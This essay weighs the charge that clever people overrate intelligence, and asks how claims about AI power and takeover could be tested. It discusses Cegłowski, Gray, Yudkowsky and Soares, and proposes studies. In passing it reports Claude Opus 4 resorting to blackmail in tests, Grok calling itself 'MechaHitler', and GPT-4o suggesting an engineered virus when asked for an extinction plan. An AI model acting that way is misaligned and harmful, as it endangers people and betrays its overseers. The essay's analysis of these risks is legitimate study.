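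For the same reason, we should pay more attention when people say something their bias would discourage. Amodei runs an AI company, so his list of five things that limit what intelligence can achieve is better evidence than his optimism about curing disease.

If the charge is true, it affects how far to trust what people say they believe about AI. The reasons they give for those beliefs may be good or bad, but vanity doesn't make them any worse.

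### The visitors in robes

Cegłowski wanted his audience to discount the explanations too. In his talk on Idle Words, he imagines that people in funny robes come to the door, say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years, and ask for help preparing humanity for "the Great Upbeaming". After an hour of questions, their case seems ironclad from the inside view, which considers their arguments. From the outside view, they look like a cult because they wear beads, live in a remote compound and speak in unison. Cegłowski would trust the outside view even if he couldn't find anything wrong with their arguments.

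He had a personal reason for this. In his twenties, he used to drive home through the forests of Vermont listening to Art Bell, a late-night radio host who interviewed conspiracy theorists, and he sometimes pulled over in terror of being abducted by a UFO. He learned that he was "an incredibly persuadable person". He also cites an essay in which Scott Alexander described reading one crackpot history of the world after another and finding each convincing, even though they contradicted one another. Alexander decided that he could not trust his judgment of such books.

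This is a better argument than the one about the robes because it applies the stopped-clock test to the listener. If a clever case for almost anything would persuade someone, they learn little from being persuaded. The argument doesn't depend on pride, so it would still apply if the visitors were modest people of average intelligence.

Cegłowski also lists signs that belief in superintelligence is a religion, such as the four ways it offers believers immortality. Gray answers that medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, and that we have to look at the arguments and the results to find out which can. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason would have lost. Gray also asks us to imagine that Norman Borlaug, the plant scientist whose wheat helped prevent famines, had predicted that he would save a billion lives.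 Hardly anyone in history could truthfully have said that, so anyone taking the outside view would have dismissed him along with the cranks.

Gray argues that a good objection should work better against false ideas than against true ones. If a clown says that 2 + 2 = 5, one can object that this implies 0 = 1, an objection that would fail if the clown had said that 2 + 2 = 4. Objecting that the speaker is a clown works equally well against both claims.

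But nearly everyone who expects to save a billion lives is mistaken, so the outside view is a reasonable way to choose a starting figure, such as the 20% above, before looking into the details. Gray partly agrees. He thinks we should take some notice when an idea seems crankish, but much less once we have heard the arguments.

In Yudkowsky's 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, a man named Arthur hears a surprising statement about rocks from a famous geologist and gives it a 90% chance of being true. He gives an equally surprising statement from a fourteen-year-old boy with a long arrest record a 10% chance. That is sensible while he has only their word to go on. If the boy produced a complete argument that Arthur could follow and check, the boy's record would hardly matter.

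Whether the charge weakens an argument depends largely on whether Arthur can check the argument. He can easily confirm that software is cheap to copy. To decide whether enough intelligence brings power over people, he has to weigh evidence about chimpanzees, chess programs, Swedish chief executives and emus, and there is no agreed way to do that. Worsnip observes that biased people often produce sophisticated arguments with no identifiable fallacy. They just give some evidence slightly too much weight. Rechecking doesn't help them much, because they use the same judgment the second time.

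Bias can also affect which arguments exist. If many clever people spend twenty years looking for reasons to think intelligence is powerful, and few look for reasons to doubt it, a newcomer will find the first group's case much better developed. One reader of *But have they engaged with the arguments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, said that critics had mostly engaged with the arguments badly, which made their opinions less worth taking seriously. Another agreed that bad replies were some evidence for the arguments, but thought people also had to account for a selection effect.

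An author's pride doesn't affect whether an argument is sound, but a reader may have good reason to be less sure that they have judged it correctly. The best remedy is to look for the strongest opposing arguments, which an accusation of vanity doesn't provide.

### Turning the charge on the critics

In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) asks when we may discount someone's opinion because of bias. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, you are at a high-school music contest and think Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat thinks the opposite, and you then learn that he is Aksel's father.

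You can reasonably ignore him. But suppose he also judges such contests for a living and has trained himself not to favor his own students. Ballantyne concludes that knowing that something tends to bias people's judgment on a question, and that it applies to this person, isn't enough. We also need to have looked for anything that might counteract it.

Clever people who believe in the power of intelligence are a less clear case than Aksel's father. The experiments by Kunda and by Dunning and colleagues suggest that people favor their own traits, but those experiments were mostly about marriages and careers. On the other side, the AI specialists in the 2022 forecasting tournament predicted AI progress better than the superforecasters did. Some discount seems fair, but probably not a large one.

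Ballantyne adds that critics must make sure they don't have the same bias, or an equally bad one. Otherwise their strategy discredits both sides.

Yudkowsky thinks people are biased toward underrating the power of intelligence. In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, he says that people's reactions to the Singularity often depend on what comes to mind in the first half-second after they hear the word "intelligence". Many think of a chess grandmaster who can't get a date, or "a college professor who can't survive outside academia." They object that intelligence is no match for a gun, and he replies that intelligence produced guns. He also thinks people find it hard to see how one ability could do many unrelated things. A promise to visit Mars excites them, but a promise to visit Mars, cure cancer and prove the Riemann hypothesis sounds wrong to them. Yet he says human intelligence cured smallpox,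 built airplanes and cultivated wheat.

In *Appreciating the Power of Intelligence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they think movies are part of the reason people expect a superintelligence to miss flaws that anyone in the theater could see. They complain that Hollywood shows characters are brilliant by making them bad at romance or giving them a British accent. In *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, a supposedly brilliant AI tries to exterminate humanity by lifting a city into the sky with rockets and dropping it. When Yudkowsky and Soares asked the language model GPT-4o for a better plan in December 2024, its answer was to engineer a virus.

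This diagnosis has no more data behind it than Smith's footnote does. It fits the surveys in which personnel managers seemed to underrate mental tests, but those were about hiring. The disagreement is also partly about what "intelligence" means. Someone who hears the word and pictures a helpless professor may judge the power of skill at abstract problems quite accurately.

Critics might also have their own reasons to belittle intelligence. People who got ahead through charm or persistence have as much reason to believe in those traits as a mathematician has to believe in intelligence. Teslo, who writes about the regulation of medicine, thinks regulation is the bottleneck. Cowen, an economist, finds the obstacles in the economy, and Henrich, an anthropologist, credits culture for human dominance. They may all be right, since they have studied these subjects more than most people have, but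 a programmer who thinks the world runs on intelligence could claim expertise too.

Many of the critics, including Cegłowski, Rao and Pinker, are also very clever people who make their living from ideas. If cleverness reliably made people overrate intelligence, they would be unlikely to make this criticism. Either the bias is weak or clever people can overcome it, and if the critics can, some believers presumably have too.

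The same arithmetic applies to critics. Suppose they would reject the thesis 80% of the time if it were false and 40% of the time if it were true. Their rejection then lowers the probability that it is true from 20% to about 11%. If a wish to belittle intelligence would make them reject the thesis 60% of the time even if it were true, their rejection lowers the probability only to about 16%.

Neither side is likely to notice its own bias. Ballantyne reviews research on the bias blind spot, the tendency to see bias more readily in others than in oneself. People judge others by their behavior but themselves by looking inward, where biased reasoning feels the same as any other kind. They also tend to assume that anyone who sees things objectively will agree with them. In one study of American and Canadian students, those who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interested bias in the president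 who ordered it than those who agreed with him did.

Ballantyne compares us to a pilot flying a small plane above 10,000 feet. Lack of oxygen may have impaired her reasoning, but her fuel calculations will seem fine to her either way. She needs an oxygen detector to find out, and nobody has a comparable instrument for beliefs about intelligence. Ballantyne recommends being less sure of our controversial opinions in general. If we discount both sides heavily, we end up near the 20% we started with and have to go back to the arguments.

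### Which predictions need intelligence to be powerful?

The charge weakens a prediction only to the extent that the prediction depends on a high estimate of what intelligence can do. Scenarios in which one machine outwits everybody depend almost entirely on such an estimate. They fail if no amount of intelligence can reliably persuade people or anticipate their resistance.

The more general case for danger has other premises. Two of the five propositions Gray says he relies on are about what computational ability achieves in gaining power and in self-improvement. The others are that a machine can grow more powerful without growing kinder, that companies have strong economic reasons to build autonomous agents that pursue whatever objective they are given, and that a general problem-solver would be easier to build without empathy than with it. People could greatly overrate intelligence and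 still be right about all three. But refuting the premise about power would damage Gray's case, because it relies on all five.

Overrating intelligence can also make people less afraid of AI. Someone who thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is right and do it has more faith in intelligence than Gray does. Cegłowski comes close to this view when he argues that complex minds probably have complex motives, so a machine built to make paperclips would be more likely to write poems about them. Gray replies that a corporation can be very complex and still try to maximize a single number, its value.

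The argument for an intelligence explosion depends more narrowly on how much intelligence helps with AI research. A reader could agree with Kelly about cells and particle colliders and still expect AI to improve itself quickly, because AI experiments run on computers. How much power the improved machine would have is a separate question.

Other dangers don't require such powerful intelligence. People could lose control by handing decisions to machines that are merely cheap and reliable. Gray finds a version of this in a 1959 novel by Stanisław Lem, whose science fiction Cegłowski recommends as a cure for silly ideas about AI. One of Lem's characters describes two rival powers building ever larger electronic strategists. Each parliament has to grant whatever its machine demands, because the other side may gain a lead during a debate. This only requires governments to believe that the better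 machine would win.

Cegłowski himself gives a reason to fear machines that aren't very intelligent. He says that people can't even build a secure webcam, and that someone had recently drained tens of millions of dollars through a flaw in Ethereum, a system for writing contracts as software. He uses these failures to mock the hope of programming good values into a superintelligence, but badly built software can do serious harm without being intelligent if enough people depend on it. He also worries about surveillance and about people using AI to exploit one another, and he compares his opponents to atomic scientists so worried about igniting the atmosphere that they forget they are making nuclear weapons. A government can spy on its citizens without a superintelligence, using ordinary microphones and a program that recognizes speech.

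Promised cures depend on intelligence more than feared disasters do, because a machine can cause a disaster by working badly but must work well to cure a disease. In his essay, Yudkowsky imagines a machine intelligence that would deliver a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and cures for cancer and aging. The cures, unlike the proof, would require experiments. If Amodei has overestimated how well intelligence can get around such requirements, the medical progress he expects in a decade could take several. Kurzweil's hope of living until a superintelligence abolishes death would be weakened most. Expecting AI to help doctors read scans, on the other hand, doesn't require great faith in intelligence.

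To be consistent, critics should therefore be harder on the promises about AI than on the fears, although they usually direct the charge at the fearful. The same discount also matters more for some decisions than for others. If it cut the chance that AI will kill a billion people from 43% to 27%, it would hardly change what a government ought to do, because either risk is intolerable. But the same cut in the chance that AI will soon cure aging could make a real difference to someone deciding whether to stop saving for old age.

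## What evidence could show the claim to be false?

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would contradict it, a property he called falsifiability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he was struck as a young man that Einstein's theory would have failed if the 1919 eclipse had shown that starlight did not bend near the sun, whereas no human behavior could have contradicted the psychoanalytic theories of Sigmund Freud or Alfred Adler. Popper once described a child to Adler, who immediately explained the case with his theory of inferiority feelings, although he had never seen the child.

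The charge that clever people overrate intelligence explains beliefs by hidden feelings, so it can be made to fit opposite beliefs. If a mathematician fears a superintelligence or longs for one, critics can say she is in awe of her own best trait. If she says that no machine could ever match her, they can say she is guarding her status. Popper's remedy was to agree beforehand which observations would refute a theory. He didn't think untestable ideas were worthless, and he accepted that one contrary result rarely settles the matter in practice, because measurements can be wrong. The charge is about a tendency, so one genius who doubts the power of intelligence wouldn't refute it. To make it testable, critics would have to say how strong they think the tendency is.

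### A study of the psychological claim

No published study seems to have tested whether people who prize intelligence rate its power higher than others do, and whether they also expect more from AI. Such a study wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers would measure how much each person prizes intelligence, ask what intelligence achieves in cases where the answer is known, and compare both with the person's forecasts about AI.

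Psychologists already have a rough measure of prizing intelligence. *Contingent self-esteem and vulnerability to depression* describes a five-item scale of how much people's self-respect depends on academic success, with items such as "I feel better about myself when I know I'm doing well academically." The wording suits students better than company founders, so researchers would need to change it for adults.

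*The Frequency of “Brilliant” and “Genius” in Teaching Evaluations* reports that Leslie, Cimpian and colleagues asked 1,820 academics in 30 disciplines whether success in their field takes an aptitude that nobody can teach. Their scale isn't suitable here because it already measures a belief about what intelligence achieves, so comparing it with other such beliefs would come close to measuring the same thing twice. It doesn't measure thinkism either. *The Brilliance–Belonging Model* points out that people at the high end of the scale think hard work is not enough without brilliance, which is different from thinking that brilliance is enough.

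The researchers should also test everyone's ability, because having intelligence and prizing it are different things. Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta tested 3,691 people for *What's really true about intelligence and IQ?* (2024) and found that those with higher IQs were less inclined to believe they could work out solutions to society's big problems. This is slight evidence against the psychological claim, but the question was about people's own abilities, and some high scorers may not care much about intelligence. About half the participants were recruited through posts on social media and similar sites, and their IQs averaged about 121, compared with 100 for the rest. A new study should therefore recruit by occupation, including nurses, sales managers and army officers as well as programmers, rather than rely on volunteers who enjoy taking IQ tests.

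Income is an obvious subject for the questions with known answers, but the answer depends on the data, so each question would have to name its survey and test. According to a figure published by Macmillan, Jay Zagorsky followed 7,403 Americans for 25 years and found a correlation of 0.30 between intelligence and later income. The Institute for Family Studies' *Can Intelligence Predict Income?* gives 0.46, using scores on the AFQT, the American military's entrance test.

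The test would also have to make sense to people who have never heard of a correlation. Researchers could ask them how often, if two people were picked at random from the survey, the one with the higher intelligence score would earn more. If scores and incomes both follow a bell curve, the answer is ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. This gives about 60% for a correlation of 0.30 and 65% for 0.46, compared with 50% for guessing. Asking the same question about conscientiousness, height and parents' income would show whether people overrate intelligence in particular or, like someone who answers 80% each time, overrate everything. The personnel staff whom Fisher and colleagues surveyed may have had this general tendency, since they overestimated how much employers can predict even though the question explained what 0% and 100% would mean.

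A test of the claim can't rely on questions whose answers are disputed. For example, personnel researchers long treated mental ability as the best predictor of job performance, but HumRRO reports that structured interviews may predict it better.

For the forecasts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contains ready-made statements, such as that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Most are about danger, though, and someone can doubt the danger because they expect machines to have no goals of their own. It would be better to ask people to suppose that by 2035 an AI surpasses every human at mathematics, programming and science. They would then estimate the chance that it halves cancer deaths within ten years, or that it could take control of a country whose government opposed it. This would separate what people think intelligence can do from how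 soon they expect machines to have it.

### How many people, and which results?

A correlation of 0.2 is a realistic one to look for. In the survey of AI experts, familiarity with ideas from AI safety had a correlation of −0.23 with the view that people overstate the catastrophic risks. The number of people needed to detect a correlation *r* is approximately

*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh *r*)² + 3

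where 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real correlation. For *r* = 0.2 this comes to about 194 people. Jim Grange's *Power Table for Correlation* gives 258 people for a 90% chance, and 782 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.1.

The study would need more people if its questionnaires were imperfect. The self-respect scale had a reliability of 0.82 among the German-speaking students. If the estimates of what intelligence achieves had a reliability of 0.7, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as about 0.15, and the study would need 346 people.

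Refuting the claim takes a larger study than supporting it. If researchers tested 194 people and found a correlation of exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from −0.14 to 0.14, and a critic could fairly say that a weak tendency might exist. With 782 people, it would run from −0.07 to 0.07. Critics should therefore state in advance the smallest correlation that would support their claim.

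Any of these results would count against the charge:

- People who prize intelligence give the same estimates as everyone else. The psychological claim is then false.
- They give higher estimates, and theirs are closer to the truth. If the right answer is 60%, and they say 62% while other people say 53%, it is the other people who misjudge intelligence.
- They overrate intelligence, but those who overrate it most expect no more from AI than the rest. The bias is then real but has no bearing on the forecasts.
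- They overrate intelligence and expect more from AI, but when researchers check their short-term forecasts a year or two later, these are as accurate as anyone's. The inference would then have little to support it.

The opposite results would support the critics but wouldn't prove that the bias causes the forecasts. To test whether it does, researchers could tell a random half of the participants the right answers and then ask everyone for their forecasts again. If people learned that they had overrated intelligence and still expected just as much from AI, their forecasts must rest on something else, possibly a good reason, since all the known answers concern differences among humans.

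### Predictions that can fail

"Intelligence is overrated" can't be proved false as a prediction, because it doesn't specify who overrates intelligence, at what task, or by how much. If an AI cured one disease, a critic could say that enthusiasts had expected ten. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't do much better than trained humans at forecasting elections can be tested, and AI forecasters have since improved enough that it's hard to say whether it will hold.

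Popper noticed that one counterexample can refute a universal statement, but nothing can verify it. "No AI will ever outwit a government" could be proved false tomorrow, but it can never be proved true. "An AI will one day outwit a government" can never be proved false, because believers can always ask for more time. Adding a deadline would make it possible to settle either prediction. Amodei's forecast for biology has a deadline of five to ten years, but that period begins only when a sufficiently powerful AI appears, so people must also agree on whether one has appeared.

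Yudkowsky and Soares offer a useful idea for a test in their online supplement to If Anyone Builds It. Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, could give most opponents a rook and still win. The largest handicap he can overcome measures how much material his skill can replace. Researchers could similarly pit an AI against a team of experienced people, give it half as much money or fewer allies, and find out how large a handicap cancels its advantage. Chess is designed to reward thinking, so these contests would need to let people lie, walk away or change sides. If the critics are right, a small handicap should be enough to make even a very clever machine lose.

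### How each side can avoid a test

The claim is hard to test if intelligence is defined as success. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, think of an intelligent character as one who "tends to actually succeed at their objectives". By that definition, a machine that fails to get its way just wasn't very intelligent, so no failure could show that intelligence lacks power. Patel had the same problem when his definition made Stalin a genius. Researchers can avoid this by measuring a machine's intelligence before a contest, using something other than whether it wins.

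Yudkowsky and Soares also say that if we can see a flaw in a superintelligence's plan, we should assume that it can see the flaw too. This is a sensible assumption about Carlsen because he has often beaten people who thought he had blundered. A superintelligence doesn't exist yet, so it has no such record, and by following the rule we would dismiss a sound objection from Elkus as easily as a silly one. But Yudkowsky and Soares claim only that we couldn't predict a superintelligence's mistakes, not that it would make none. That can be tested on existing AI. If people can reliably say beforehand how a system will go wrong at some task, the assumption isn't yet justified for that system at that task.

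Critics can also explain away evidence against them by calling each machine success "narrow" after it happens, as they did with chess, then Go, then mathematics. In *Doesn’t intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if your sister is better than you at two thousand things and you are better at one, it is silly to insist that you are equals. That is fair, but the count could mislead if most of the two thousand skills were closely related, such as branches of algebra. Critics could settle the matter by naming the skills that would impress them before a machine has any of them.

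Either side can also say that the decisive evidence will come later. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, who work for the AI company Mechanize, accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of doing this. They argue that a theory that makes predictions only about superintelligence can't be tested while a test would still be useful. Their criticism is mainly of claims about a machine's goals rather than its power.

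Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of "alien drives" in six kinds of misbehavior by current systems, including blackmail by Claude Opus 4 and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that all six are distinctly human, noting for example that Hitler was a person. Both theories fit the incidents after the fact, but neither side had said beforehand what alien misbehavior would look like.

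Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to friendly behavior because developers train models to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings homemade cookies plans to poison the office. The suspicion is more reasonable for a model, since nobody trained the coworker to bring cookies. But if blackmail is evidence for alien drives, then a model's failure to blackmail anyone in the same test must be at least weak evidence against them. Similarly, someone who would take an AI's victory over human negotiators as a sign of the power AI will have can't dismiss its defeat by saying that the machine is still too weak.

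Finally, people can treat disagreement as a sign of bias. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that those who hope to outmaneuver a superintelligence may suffer from "optimism bias", and the critics suggest that those who believe in the power of intelligence may be influenced by vanity. Popper remembered Marxists who found class bias in every newspaper, especially in what it left out. Questions with known answers avoid this problem, because an answer of 60% is right if the true figure is 60%, whatever the person's motives.

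### "String theory for computer programmers"

In a talk published on his website, Idle Words, Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about but "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". String theory is a proposed account of what matter is ultimately made of, and no existing particle collider is powerful enough to test it directly. He pictured believers building crystal palaces of thought, climbing inside and pulling the ladder up after them.

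In 2016 predictions about machines smarter than people were largely untestable, because there weren't any such machines. In his reply for MIRI, Gray admitted that the difficulty of testing predictions about advanced AI was "a huge problem". MIRI tried to make its ideas precise enough for others to refute on paper. Gray quotes Yudkowsky's advice to ask how one would solve a problem with unlimited computing power, since a plan that simple fits on a whiteboard, where someone can point at it and say "Wrong". This can expose bad reasoning, but it can't show that the premises describe real machines. Amodei and his colleague Chris Olah had already helped to write a research agenda on safety problems that people could study in existing systems, so Cegłowski's remark was too sweeping even then. His own suggestion that a superintelligence might be crippled by despair couldn't be tested either.

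The remark is much less true now. Researchers can put a model in an invented situation and see whether it resorts to blackmail. They can also measure how well it forecasts events, or how many experiments its judgment makes unnecessary. Barnett and colleagues add that OpenAI made its models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, watching for problems and fixing them.

Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, observe that nobody should test the prediction of extinction directly unless they are already confident that it is false. Even indirect evidence usually requires building powerful AI, which adds to the risk if there is one. They therefore ask what a theoretical model would need to include. In their example, Bob tells Alice that her rocket will miss the moon because the moon moves. A model that tests Bob's argument must include the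 moon's movement, though it can be inaccurate in many other ways.

A model of extinction by AI would have to include a world that the machine can take apart and in which humanity can die out, rather than treat "harm" as a single action the machine either takes or doesn't. To give a rigorous answer, the model would also have to be simple enough for experts to prove which strategy is nearly the best. Some kinds of poker are that simple, but a realistic simulation of the world is not. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that the danger, if it exists, might be "invisible to current scientific methods".

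They reach this conclusion by assuming a machine that can pursue its goal with unlimited skill, and leave open whether such a machine is realistic. The factual claim is about what intelligence can achieve short of that, which researchers can study safely with weaker machines in small contests.

It is harder to say how far the results would apply to stronger machines. Yudkowsky and Soares think engineers can test their ideas only while AI is too weak to kill everyone, and must then get it right the first time. Barnett and colleagues expect many stages in between, and give the example of Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which couldn't take over the world. Repeating the handicap contests with each new model would provide some evidence. Steady gains would support Barnett and colleagues' view, while a sudden jump would suggest that earlier tests might not apply.

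### What would each side concede?

At the end of his MIRI reply, Gray recommends looking for "cruxes", propositions on which a change of mind would bring one person around to the other's view. His own are the five propositions his case rests on, which concern power, self-improvement, benevolence, commercial incentives and empathy. He says the list is incomplete and that he and Cegłowski would have to work out a better one together. Few people in this dispute have been so open about what would change their minds, but some of his propositions are easier to refute than others. The one about self-improvement includes a doubling time nearer to weeks than years. Gray should give it up if AI systems did most AI research for several years and progress still took years to double. The proposition about power applies only when other things are equal. They never quite are, so a defender could always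 blame some other difference when a clever machine failed. Handicap contests would remove much of that excuse, because the researchers would control the other differences.

Cegłowski offered no such list. One drawn up for the critics as a group might say that they would take predictions of superintelligent power much more seriously if:

- an AI with less money and fewer allies than experienced human rivals kept beating them in contests where people could lie or refuse to cooperate, which would count against Elkus
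- laboratories using AI made comparable discoveries about living cells with a tenth of the experiments, which would count against Kelly
- AI proved much better than trained swindlers at getting people to act against their own interests, which would count against Narayanan and Kapoor
- American economic growth averaged 5% a year for five years because of AI, which would count against Cowen

The critics might reject any of these tests as unfair, but they would then need to propose a better one. Each test also needs a deadline. Cowen has already given a number, half a percentage point of extra growth a year, and would only have to add the date.
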